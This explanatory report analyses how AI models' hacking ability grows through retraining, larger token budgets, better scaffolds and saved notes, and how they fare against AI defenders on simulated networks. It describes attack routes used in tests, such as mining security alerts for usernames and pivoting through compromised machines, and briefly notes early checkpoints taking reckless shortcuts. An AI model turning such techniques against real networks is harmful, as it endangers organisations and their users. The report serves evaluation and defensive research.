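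According to ITPro, Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's hacking skill during training, meaning to reduce it while leaving other skills intact. Mowshowitz writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the resulting model was ahead of Opus 4.6 in general but similar to it in hacking.

If the experiment worked, hacking skill doesn't rise automatically with a model's other skills, and developers have some control over it. But a flat score could also mean the model had become less willing to attack rather than less able to. The distinction matters because someone who got hold of the weights could probably restore willingness with a little training, while restoring a missing skill would take more work.

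A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a checkpoint on security tasks and another on the same amount of ordinary programming, then give both the same hacking tests. Testing a third copy with no extra training would show how much each kind of training added. Neither company appears to have published such a comparison for its leading models. The evidence so far suggests that general training alone can produce a very strong hacker, but nobody outside the companies seems to know how much security training adds.

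### Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview

Two checkpoints of the same model differ in fewer ways than two releases, which mix changes in size, data and training methods. On AISI's ranges, the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, and the later one completed it in 6 of 10. Only the later one completed "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts.

Anthropic's system card for the model confirms the basic difference between the versions. Outside partners tested the hacking skills of an early snapshot, which completed a simulated attack on a corporate network but failed on a simulated industrial system. The card doesn't name the tester, but the results match AISI's first report. According to Epoch AI, the stronger version is the one that Project Glasswing's members received on 7 April.

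The later checkpoint had therefore had more training, but Anthropic doesn't say how much or of what kind. At least some of it concerned the model's behaviour. Early versions had occasionally taken reckless shortcuts, and Anthropic says those versions came before some of its most effective training interventions. So part of the gain could have come from the model behaving more steadily over a long task, rather than from new knowledge of hacking.

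Luck could explain part of the difference too. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the later one would still lead by at least 6 to 3 about 18% of the time. For "Cooling Tower", the chance is about 10%, assuming the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts. Both would happen together only about 2% of the time, so the later checkpoint probably was better, but by how much is very uncertain.

Epoch AI's index of hacking skill gives a similar result. The early version scored about the same as GPT-5.5, perhaps three or four months of ordinary progress behind the April version. Anthropic's staff began using the first early version on 24 February, six weeks before the April launch. If AISI's first checkpoint dates from around then, hacking skill grew more than twice as fast during this training run as it usually did across the industry. However, both index scores have wide margins of error,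 and the checkpoint's date is a guess.

If skill builds up this quickly during training, an outside test of an early checkpoint may understate what the finished model can do.

### What comes back from users

Anthropic's list of training data for Mythos Preview does not mention customers' sessions, although it includes "private datasets", which could include them. The company also pays workers to compare answers and to attack its models in safety tests. Cursor, by contrast, says openly that it retrains its programming model on users' sessions every few hours.

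A developer's staff can also use what they learn from one release to train the next. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes an OpenAI researcher who used GPT-5.3-Codex to search session logs for signs such as users having to clarify what they meant. Someone who finds a common failure this way can build practice tasks that target it, without training on the sessions themselves. At Anthropic, several full-time employees spent months on recurring problems with its models, such as giving wrong answers to direct questions.

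Security products could supply unusually good feedback for training. OpenAI says Codex Security, its tool for finding and fixing flaws, has scanned more than 30 million code changes across over 30,000 codebases. It says human reviewers have marked more than 70,000 of the tool's findings as fixed, and automatic checks have marked over 500,000 more. If OpenAI trained on those results, its next model could learn from successes and failures at thousands of organisations. A fix is good evidence that a flaw was real, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could have exploited the flaw.

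Training on sessions pooled by a developer would still be very different from one agent learning from its own mistakes, because the pool can include tricks that a single agent would probably never see. Suppose a useful trick comes up in one session out of 10,000. An agent that works through 200 sessions has about a 2% chance of seeing it. A developer that collects a million sessions gets about 100 examples and can teach the trick to every copy of the next model.

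Pooling sessions helps much less with a lesson about one company's network, because that lesson may appear in only one session in a million and be averaged out in training.

Patel describes Millidge's suggestion for combining pooled and individual learning. Agents would learn on the job and then bring what they learned back to a central model, which would absorb it in batches. Patel expects diminishing returns, since the millionth AI consultant is unlikely to see something important that all the others missed. Hacking may be a partial exception, because one agent's rare discovery could be very valuable to the rest. A single unusual flaw in a widely used program can give an attacker access to thousands of machines.

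### Shorter intervals and faster progress

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later. GPT-6 Astra followed after another 13 months. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That is at least seven steps in 13 months, an average of less than two months per step.

Anthropic has released its Mythos models at a similar pace. Mythos 5 came two months after Mythos Preview, Mythos 5.1 almost three months later, and Mythos 5.2 a little over two months after that. Comparisons with 2023 are imprecise because companies now name small updates that they might once have shipped quietly or not at all, but customers clearly get new weights much more often than they did then.

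Outside testers have to work quickly to keep up. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, for ten business days and tested it on five tasks.

Shorter intervals between releases wouldn't by themselves make AI improve faster. If developers released models twice as often and each was half as large an improvement, skill would grow at the same rate as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they were between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a release two months after the last one brings as much improvement as a release after four months used to.

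*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR reached this estimate. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined the performance of released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without that help, instead of twice the old rate.

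The estimate is much less precise than "twice as fast" suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an overall interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

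Anthropic had also noticed an acceleration in April. Its index of general ability had risen 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period before Mythos Preview as it had earlier, depending on where the company placed the start of the acceleration. Anthropic concluded at the time that human research was responsible. Technical staff who answered a survey estimated that they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as they would be without AI, but the company estimated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast. Promising ideas still need large experiments, which take computing power as well as people.

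METR's later finding doesn't necessarily contradict this. METR also thought that factors other than AI played a larger role in late 2025, and the models that helped build Mythos Preview were weaker than the ones Anthropic's staff were using by October. AI may have become much more useful to researchers over those months.

METR did not measure hacking separately. Its finding probably applies to hacking tasks that a computer can score, because those tasks are well specified and general improvements have carried over to them before. The finding is weaker evidence about attacks on defended networks.

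## How much can a released model improve without retraining?

A released model can get much better results without any change to its weights. Users can let it work for longer, run it in a better scaffold, or give it notes from earlier tasks. On AISI's simulated company network, giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens improved results about as much as switching to Mythos Preview, which came out two months later. Attackers have no reason to hold these conditions fixed, as testers do to compare releases fairly.

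### Larger token budgets

An agent works in turns, issuing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Every turn uses tokens, so a larger token budget lets the agent look in more places and gives it more chances to recover from mistakes. Tens of millions of tokens don't fit in a context window, so very long attempts also need help from the scaffold. AISI used compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a session so the model can keep working.

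The best evidence comes from AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which varied the model and the budget separately. AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on "The Last Ones" and on a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system.

On "The Last Ones", the average number of steps completed at 10 million tokens per attempt rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, a gain of 8.1 steps over 18 months of releases. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. A 59% improvement would take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI later reported for it with the larger budget. Ten times the tokens therefore added about six steps, roughly three-quarters of the gain from the releases.

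The gains followed the logarithm of the budget. For Opus 4.6, the relationship is roughly:

average steps ≈ 9.8 + 6 × log₁₀(tokens / 10 million)

Each doubling of the token budget adds about 1.8 steps, and each doubling takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before. AISI saw no plateau up to 100 million tokens. If the trend continued, Opus 4.6 would average about 22 steps with a billion tokens, which is what Mythos Preview averaged with 100 million.

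The line might not continue that far, because the later steps take longer. The best single run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that those 22 would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. (It later raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.) Judged by expert time, the six steps that Opus 4.6 gained from a larger budget were probably harder than most of the steps that separated it from GPT-4o.

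Results on the industrial network were much worse. The newest models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

Raising a token limit takes little money and no technical skill. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with Irregular, reports that attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved at 50 million tokens but not at 10 million.

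Repeating short attempts can be a better use of money than raising the token limit. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If every attempt uses its whole budget, the short attempts need an average of 40 million tokens per success (2 million / 0.05), and the long ones need about 167 million (50 million / 0.30). Twenty-five short attempts use as many tokens as one long attempt, and if they were independent, they would have a 72% chance of at least one success.

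But real attempts on the same task are not independent. An average success rate of 5% may mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, in which case repeating short attempts would not solve any more tasks. Long budgets matter most for tasks that cannot be finished quickly. AISI and Irregular found that as they raised the turn limit, the cost per success fell and then rose, because the extra turns went to attempts in which the model had already made a fatal mistake.

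### Ten months of progress from five times the tokens

In a Lyptus Research study, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it had five times as many tokens, The Decoder reported. That is about 1.8 doublings, the gain expected from about ten months of new releases at Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months.

The ten-month estimate is probably too high. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. The model therefore got a second attempt at those tasks as well as more tokens, with no risk of failing the tasks it had already passed.

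The second chance alone could account for much of the gain. If a model has a probability p of solving a task in one attempt, and testers rerun it after a failure, its chance of success becomes 1 − (1 − p)², which reaches 50% when p is only 29%. With a success-curve slope of a = 0.7, as in the earlier time-horizon example, a model with a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours has a 29% chance of solving tasks of about 7.4 hours. Rerunning failures would then raise its measured horizon to about 7.4 hours, even without extra tokens. The rest of the rise, to 10.5 hours, would equal only about three months of progress.

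That is the extreme case, because it assumes that the result of every attempt is random. If GPT-5.3 Codex would have failed the same tasks again with the old limit, all ten months come from the extra tokens. The true figure is probably in between. An attacker who can retry gets the whole benefit, whether it comes from new attempts or from extra tokens.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, avoided this problem by measuring the budget's effect within a single set of attempts. They gave models up to $2.10 per challenge on Cybench, then counted how many successes had cost less than a lower limit. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 76.1% of the challenges for $0.80 or less and 86.4% for $2.10 or less. Both figures come from the same attempts, so the weights and scaffold were identical. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% with the full budget, but it had already solved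 most of those for $0.80 or less.

Raising the spending cap helped much less in the defensive test, where models investigated past break-ins by searching security logs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it made more searches. Success depended more on choosing good searches than on making more of them. Persistence may help more in hacking puzzles because a failed attempt usually produces an error message, whereas a useless log search may reveal nothing about where to look next.

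A small token limit can also hide an ability completely. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. That is about $2.30 per million tokens. The fastest run cost $50, which would buy about 22 million tokens at that price. AISI used a limit of 10 million tokens for many of its earlier comparisons. Under that limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have failed every time and looked no better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

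### Better scaffolds

Elaborate scaffolds divide the work among several copies of the model, so that one plans, another checks each command before it runs, and a third judges whether it worked.

*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) compares a scaffold of this kind, built at Google, with simpler ones running the same model. The table gives the success rates for two successive releases of Google's Gemini Pro. C-Agent is the simple agent that came with Cybench, and "no scaffold" means the model received the code and had to answer without running anything.

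| Scaffold | Cybench, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cybench, Gemini 3 Pro | CyberGym, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CyberGym, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 13.6% | 18.5% | 8.3% | 12.1% |
| C-Agent | 31.8% | 47.8% | 15.8% | 21.5% |
| Co-RedTeam | 59.1% | 63.7% | 31.5% | 37.3% |

Changing the scaffold often improved scores more than changing the model. On Cybench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.1% with the Co-RedTeam scaffold, 27 points higher than with C-Agent. Upgrading to Gemini 3 Pro but keeping C-Agent added only 16 points, for a score of 47.8%. Co-RedTeam took slightly less time per task than C-Agent, so its higher score didn't come from running longer.

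The researchers then removed parts of Co-RedTeam one at a time. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could no longer run commands and see the results, its score on Cybench fell from 59.1% to 17.5%, close to its score with no scaffold. No other part mattered nearly as much. Removing the tool for browsing code lowered the score by 11.6 points, and removing the check on planned commands lowered it by 6.8.

This suggests that scaffolds can't keep producing gains of that size. Letting a model see the results of its commands helps enormously, but every serious hacking agent already does this. Further gains have to come from better planning, checking and memory, which added less. He and colleagues also had an interest in their own system doing well, and may have tuned it more than they tuned its competitors.

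Another elaborate scaffold, ARTEMIS, produced no clear gain on the same test. It has a supervisor that can create any number of helpers and write expert instructions for each. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared it with Cybench's simple agent, using GPT-5 in both. ARTEMIS scored higher, but its creators attributed the difference to chance. They designed it for long operations on real networks, where losing track is a bigger danger than in a short puzzle, so Cybench may not show its benefits.

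A scaffold that helps an agent keep track of its findings raised the success rate on a simulated network from 20.0% to 42.9%. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) cites the experiment, which used a component called G-CTR. G-CTR maps the routes the agent has found so far, ranks them using game theory and puts a short digest back into the context window. Each success also cost 2.7 times less, and the agent behaved much more consistently from run to run. Because the digest came from the agent's own discoveries, much of the gain must have come from organising what the model had already found.

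### Notes from earlier tasks

A scaffold can also save notes from one task for use in later ones. It usually does this by picking out the important parts of the agent's raw records, according to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated security-testing agents.

Co-RedTeam keeps three kinds of notes: signs that a certain type of flaw is present, general strategies, and specific commands that worked or failed. After each task, a language model extracts lessons from the records. During later tasks, a search returns the three notes that best match the agent's question.

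A rising score over a series of tasks doesn't prove that the notes are helping, because the later tasks might simply be easier. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving the same agent the same task with its accumulated experience and again with that experience erased:

gain from notes = P(success with notes kept) − P(success with notes erased)

It also recommends comparing the agent with one that has fixed reference material. Without that comparison, it's unclear whether the agent improved because it gained experience or because it had something useful to read.

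He et al. tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without long-term memory. Without it, the model's score fell from 59.1% to 50.0% on Cybench and from 31.5% to 22.6% on CyberGym. On BountyBench, which uses flaws that companies paid rewards for, its success rate at building exploits fell from 60% to 40%. The Cybench difference amounts to fewer than four of its 40 tasks and could easily be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for a drop on all three tests.

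The researchers had started the agent's memory with a small set of notes from security databases and human experts. Deleting the memory also deleted these notes, so the 8.9-point loss on CyberGym can't all be attributed to losing the agent's own experience.

In a second experiment, the researchers compared four versions of the agent as each worked through CyberGym's tasks in order. The first had no memory, and the second had the experts' notes but couldn't add to them. The third started with nothing and wrote its own notes, and the fourth started with the experts' notes and added to them.

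The experts' notes helped at the start, but the two agents that couldn't write notes soon stopped improving, while the two that could kept getting better. The agent that could write notes but started with none gradually closed the gap with those that started with the experts' notes. The agent that started with the experts' notes and could also write its own did best. Easier tasks later in the series can't explain this, because they would also have helped the agents that took no notes.

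This is good evidence that a frozen model can get better at a security task through its own experience, though it comes from one model on one test. The researchers plotted the average success rate over the latest 100 tasks, and when that rate is around 25%, it can easily move four points by chance. The notes may also be less general than they look. If many tasks in the series came from the same software projects, an agent could do better by remembering how to set up each project, which would help little with unfamiliar software.

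Experiments outside security give mixed results for notes. *Memory Tax* (2026) gave a small model experience from earlier tasks, either as distilled lessons or as worked examples (full records of the most similar tasks). Distilled lessons could do better than worked examples on website tasks. When the model had to use software tools, several of the more sophisticated methods did worse than showing it the worked examples. An exact record of a successful command may be more useful than general advice about commands, and this is probably true of much of hacking too.

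Notes can also go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on tasks that depended on information from an earlier task. They succeeded 3% to 10% of the time without that information and 97% to 100% of the time with it. When the researchers made the earlier experience obsolete, success dropped to 46% after one earlier task. It dropped further, to 26%, after ten, because agents with more experience relied on it more. Obsolete experience was still better than none in this test. Hackers' notes would go out of date whenever a company changed its passwords, updated its software or rearranged its network.

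### New learning or unused skill

Larger budgets mostly give a model more opportunities to use skill it already has. When a model attempts a task repeatedly, its hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than its first, and if it has no chance of solving the task, more attempts won't help.

Many failures seem to involve knowledge that the model had but didn't use. *Watching Agents Work*, a study of hacking agents' records by the security company ProjectDiscovery, describes one agent that named the right flaw and the right method three times in forty turns and did something else each time. Another read the correct machine name in a file and then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong machine. More training could make such mistakes rarer, but so could a scaffold that kept the plan in view or a budget that allowed another attempt.

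ProjectDiscovery distinguishes a model that can't carry out an attack from one that could have under better conditions. Both get the same low success rate, so the score alone can't be used to tell them apart. The score is a minimum estimate of what the model can do, and someone with a better scaffold may later get more out of the same weights.

Notes can do more than this, because they can contain facts that were never in the weights. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) gives a clear example. Its 13 agents spent 30 hours exploring a simulated world with 12 blocks, enough to build two towers. Almost all of them discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produced more blocks. One of them averaged six towers, but only two after the researchers erased every mention of this trick from its memory files. Its scores on three other goals didn't change.

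The agent had learned something in the ordinary sense, and the knowledge was in a text file. A hacking agent could learn how a company names its servers in the same way, though this isn't learning on the job, because the model's weights don't change.

Co-RedTeam's notes are harder to classify. A note that a particular program needs an unusual setting gives the model new information, but a note advising it to check the configuration before attacking may only repeat what the model would have said if asked. To separate the two, researchers could have the model write advice before its first task and compare the effect of that advice with the effect of notes it writes later. The experiment by He and colleagues had no such comparison, so some of the gain that seems to come from experience may come from skill the model already had but wasn't using.

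### Why the gains don't divide neatly

Newer models often gain more than older ones from the same increase in token budget, so the growth in hacking skill can't be neatly divided into a percentage from new weights and a percentage from how people use them. AISI and Irregular compared models released before November 2025 with models released during that month. Both groups did better with more tokens, but the newer models kept improving at budgets where the older ones had nearly stopped.

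In the seven-model study, the share of the improvement credited to new weights depends on whether the model upgrade or the larger token budget is counted first. The average rose by about 14.3 steps from GPT-4o with 10 million tokens to Opus 4.6 with 100 million. If the upgrade is counted first, the new weights add 8.1 steps and the extra tokens add 6.2, so the weights account for 57% of the improvement. AISI never ran GPT-4o with more than 10 million tokens, but if the larger budget had gained it one step, counting the tokens first would credit the weights with the other 13.3 steps, or 93%.

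He and colleagues tested every combination of two models and two scaffolds, so their results allow the same calculation without a guess. On Cybench, moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro with C-Agent to Gemini 3 Pro with Co-RedTeam adds 31.9 points. Changing the model adds 16.0 of those points if it is done before changing the scaffold, but only 4.6 if it is done after. Here the better scaffold seems to have already provided part of the gain that the newer model would otherwise have brought.

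On CyberGym, it hardly matters whether the model or the scaffold is upgraded first. The new model adds 5.7 or 5.8 points and the new scaffold adds 15.7 or 15.8, so the new model accounts for about 27% of the improvement. The notes alone added 8.9 points, more than the new model did. But this was a single model upgrade, and other releases have brought much larger gains. GPT-6 Astra, for example, more than doubled its predecessor's score on Irregular's tests of whole attacks.

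A stronger model doesn't always need the extra budget, either. Co-RedTeam can revise its plan up to 20 times. Gemini 3 Pro reached its best score on Cybench after about 13 rounds, while Gemini 2.5 Pro needed about 17 and still scored lower. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, and its successor's took 15.4. A new release saves tokens on tasks that both models can do. Its greater ability to use a large budget matters more on tasks the older model can't finish.

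That ability seems to depend largely on training. AISI says it can't precisely separate the contributions of the model and the scaffold, but it saw a difference between older and newer models that used the same type of scaffold. Older models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and struggled to plan far ahead, so they wasted most of the extra tokens. Part of what a user gains by raising the token limit therefore comes from improvements the developer made to the weights before release.

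## What can a released model not learn until the next one?

A released model can't gain lasting skill from its own attacks. How much this matters depends on what it needs to learn. General techniques, such as turning a memory flaw into control of a program, work against many targets. Knowledge of newly published flaws loses value as people install the fixes. Knowledge of one target, such as which server holds the backups and who has the password, is useless anywhere else. A model learns general techniques well from retraining, but it learns about new flaws late and learns almost nothing about individual targets. Until the next release, it has to read or work out anything else it needs during the attack.

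### General techniques

With a release every two months and four months of preparation for each, a new technique takes five months on average to reach a released model's weights. But even with frozen weights, a capable model can sometimes devise attacks it hasn't seen before. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, the two Astra models were given only an objective. Zorz reports that they devised new techniques for the obstacles they met, drawing on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems.

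A released model loses what it discovers in a session when the session ends, unless it has saved notes. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that language models are weakest at carrying over what they learn. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts will learn the next one faster, but there is no universal recipe for getting a model to apply what it learns in one context to later tasks.

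On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in 12 times. If each run started with no memory of the earlier ones, it had to find a way in each time. At the median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, the 12 runs would come to about 185 hours and $2,000. A human team that had broken in once would probably need far less time to do it again.

This doesn't matter to an attacker with a single target, because one success is enough. An attacker with a thousand similar targets would pay for the same research each time, but $168 is still very little compared with a specialist's wages. The essay on continual learning similarly concedes that continual learning isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal, even if people learn a new field more efficiently than models do.

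### Flaws published after training ends

Attackers now begin scanning for a newly announced flaw within minutes, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis of AI-assisted hacking by the American think tank CSIS. A model released five months later can help them exploit that flaw only against organisations that still haven't fixed it.

However, the announcement is text, so a model can read it straight away. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 could exploit most of the flaws it was told about. Supplying this kind of knowledge in the session is usually better than retraining, because the model gets it in time.

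A model might still be worse at exploiting a new flaw, even when given a description of it, because its training data lacks the discussion, patches and sample exploits that build up around older flaws. Researchers can check this by comparing each flaw's disclosure date with the model's training cutoff, as *PentestEval* (2025) does.

*SEC-bench* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku on 15 flaws from before the end of each model's training data and 15 from after it. Neither model was consistently better on the older flaws. At repairing flaws, GPT-4o scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the newer ones and Haiku 6.7 points lower. With 15 flaws in each group, that difference is a single flaw, and chance could easily produce a larger one. The experiment is a reason to doubt that old models relied entirely on memory, but it could have missed a substantial advantage on the older flaws.

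The gap is bigger for hacking puzzles. *CTFusion* (2026) tests agents on previously unreleased puzzles from live competitions. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) reports that agents solved 6.3% of the live puzzles, compared with 14.4% of those in an older public collection. Some of the difference may come from memorised solutions, but the live puzzles may also have been harder.

Adding web search raised one agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, but several of the flags it submitted came from published solutions, so the score is not a reliable measure of skill. This matters much less to an attacker, for whom a copied exploit is just as useful if it works.

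The best evidence from recent models is that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on OpenAI's version with newer flaws, although the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Even a 39% success rate would be very useful to a criminal, because those flaws dated from roughly the three months before the model's release.

In defensive work, *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) found that all the models it tested had trouble analysing emerging threats, and that models specialised in security failed particularly often. Its explanation is that their narrower training leaves them less able to adapt. This suggests that a developer can't make up for old data just by adding more security training, though analysing reports about attackers is quite different from breaking into a computer.

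Many attacks don't need new flaws. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. A model's training data could cover weaknesses like these even if it ended a year earlier.

### The details of one target

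Retraining teaches a model little about a particular company's network, so the agent has to learn it during the attack, which it can do surprisingly well. Zero Energy has three separate Windows domains, for the office, management and research. The models started without a password for any of them and took over the research domain by combining what they learned on different machines.

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) set Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to attack simulated networks guarded by AI defenders. In one run, the attacker got into the security monitoring system and searched more than 48,000 alerts for usernames. In another, it found a password that the defender's own protection script had left in a temporary folder. When the defender locked down the server that controls the Windows accounts, the attacker reached it through another machine it had already taken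 over.

All of this happened in a few hours, without any change to the weights. A human intruder who spends months in a network may pick up details that no scan returns, such as which administrator ignores warnings. An agent could save some of these details in its notes if it recognised that they were worth saving.

Anything an attacker knows about a target can also become false without warning. If the company changes its passwords, for example, the ones the attacker stole no longer work. Tests in which somebody is defending the network would show how well a frozen model copes with such changes.

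### Tests with active defenders

AISI has not yet published such a test. In April 2026, it said it planned to build simulated networks with monitoring and real-time incident response, but in July it reported that its networks still had no active defenders.

Zero Energy's machines ran automated endpoint protection, software that watches each computer for signs of an attack, but there was no security team and no human or AI to respond to an incident. Zorz lists several other ways the network was easier to attack than a real one might be. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. A router mistake also let the models reach protected services without first taking over the machines in front of them.

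The machines also lacked any security update from September 2026 or later. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, so the machines were at least two months out of date. The result is strong evidence that a frozen model can learn its way through an unfamiliar network, but it doesn't show whether the model could do so against defenders who notice and respond.

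*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* provides the most direct comparison, using the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker's success rate ranged from 41% to 100% without defenders and from 0% to 55% with them. On one network of 6 machines and another of 30, the best defensive arrangement reduced the share of flags the attacker captured from 100% to zero. On a simulated company network, the attacker compromised 45% fewer machines and progressed about a third as fast.

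Alias Robotics, the company behind much of this research, develops its own defensive model, so it benefits from results that make AI defenders look good. But its model failed on the company network. It detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did when defending, but lost 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. It had failed to change the passwords and locked itself out.

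Balassone and colleagues, several of whom work at the same company, then ran 20 longer contests. The defender got a 30-minute head start, and the attacker had about five and a half hours. All ten attacks on a company network succeeded, and all ten on a military-style network failed or ended in stalemate.

The researchers credit the layout of the military network, which separates its parts so that breaking into one doesn't give access to the rest. The time limit may have mattered too. In their earlier work, an AI attacker with no opposition needed about 48 hours to take over the military network, compared with four for the company network. They argue that more time would not have helped, because the attackers had run out of ideas and were repeating their scans. They may be right, but the same model had previously succeeded with almost nine times as long, so it's hard to be confident.

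Detecting the attacker quickly made little difference. The fastest detection took eight minutes, and the attacker still took over all 12 machines. In three other attacks on the company network, the defender never noticed the intruder. Changing the default passwords on security tools before the attack began helped most. Opus 4.6 lost an average of 4.6 machines when it defended the company network, while the smaller Alias Robotics model, which failed to change those passwords, lost 9.8.

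These results therefore support the sceptics less than they might seem to. Defenders clearly make attacks harder, but the measures that worked best, separating networks and changing passwords, would also stop a human who learns on the job. To test the sceptics' claim, researchers would have to run a long series of contests in which the defender learns from each one, and compare how a frozen model and a human team perform as attackers.

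### Repeated habits and repeated failures

The same experiments do show that a frozen model tends to repeat its methods. Balassone and colleagues told Opus 4.6 to imitate five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. It began all 20 attacks by scanning the network, listing the services it found and guessing passwords, whichever group it was imitating. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, it took over the security tool Velociraptor and used it to send commands to other machines.

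Several of the imitated groups are known for hiding their activity, and the instructions described their methods. Opus 4.6 still didn't try to disguise its traffic or erase its traces. This suggests that instructions alone don't easily override a habit, although the researchers haven't yet tried instructions that focus on stealth.

The attacker also repeated failures within a session. On the military network it made more than 50,000 password guesses in one run and more than 80,000 in another, without getting any further. An experienced human would probably have stopped much sooner, if only because so many failed logins are easy to notice.

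The attacks varied more from run to run in their later stages, once the attacker had found something specific to work with. All 20 runs used the same model, scaffold and hacking tools, so some of the uniformity may come from the software around the model, which an attacker could change in an afternoon.

There is less evidence on whether a model fails at the same point in separate attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, but AISI's announcement doesn't show whether it got stuck in the same place. "Cooling Tower" is a clearer case. AISI reported that the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview got stuck among the office computers and that the later one got past them. The later checkpoint's new weights probably let it solve a problem that the early one had not solved in repeated attempts.

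### Defenders who study the model

Habits like these would let defenders adapt to a frozen model. A security team could set an alarm for the model's usual first move, or plant a fake copy of the tool it often takes over. The model's notes might help it avoid a trap it has already encountered, but the habit would last until the next release.

The precedent for this is AlphaStar, the StarCraft program whose regular opponents may have learned how to beat it. In security, defenders could likewise study the habits that Balassone and colleagues recorded, but the defenders in their study didn't carry lessons from one attack to the next. CSIS describes two families of ransomware, FunkLocker and RALord, that share encryption flaws because their makers relied on code templates from the same AI tool, WormGPT. Someone who found a way to recover files from one might be able to use it on the other. CSIS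 doesn't report that anyone did, so this example shows a shared weakness but doesn't show defenders adapting to a model.

How much defenders could gain depends on how long the model stays in use. Suppose they need L months to recognise a habit and change their systems, and attackers use the model for T months. The defenders then benefit for a fraction of that time:

share of time protected = 1 − L/T

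If L is six weeks and attackers use the model for six months, defenders are ahead for 75% of that time. If attackers switch to a new model after two months, the figure falls to 25%, and if they switch within six weeks, defenders never catch up. This assumes that each new model lacks its predecessor's habits. If developers train successive models on similar data, many habits could survive, and the defenders' work would stay useful for longer.

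In practice L may be long. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He expects automated defences to struggle to keep pace. Small organisations are even worse off, because most see too few attacks to learn how any model tends to attack. They would depend on security companies that pool information from many customers.

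Attackers can also respond without retraining a model, by rewriting the instructions, changing the scaffold or renting a model from a different developer. The adaptation argument is therefore strongest when an attacker with only one good model runs a long campaign against one organisation with a skilled security team.

### One lesson for every copy

When a developer retrains a model to use a technique, every copy of the new release has it on the first day, an advantage that human hackers don't have.

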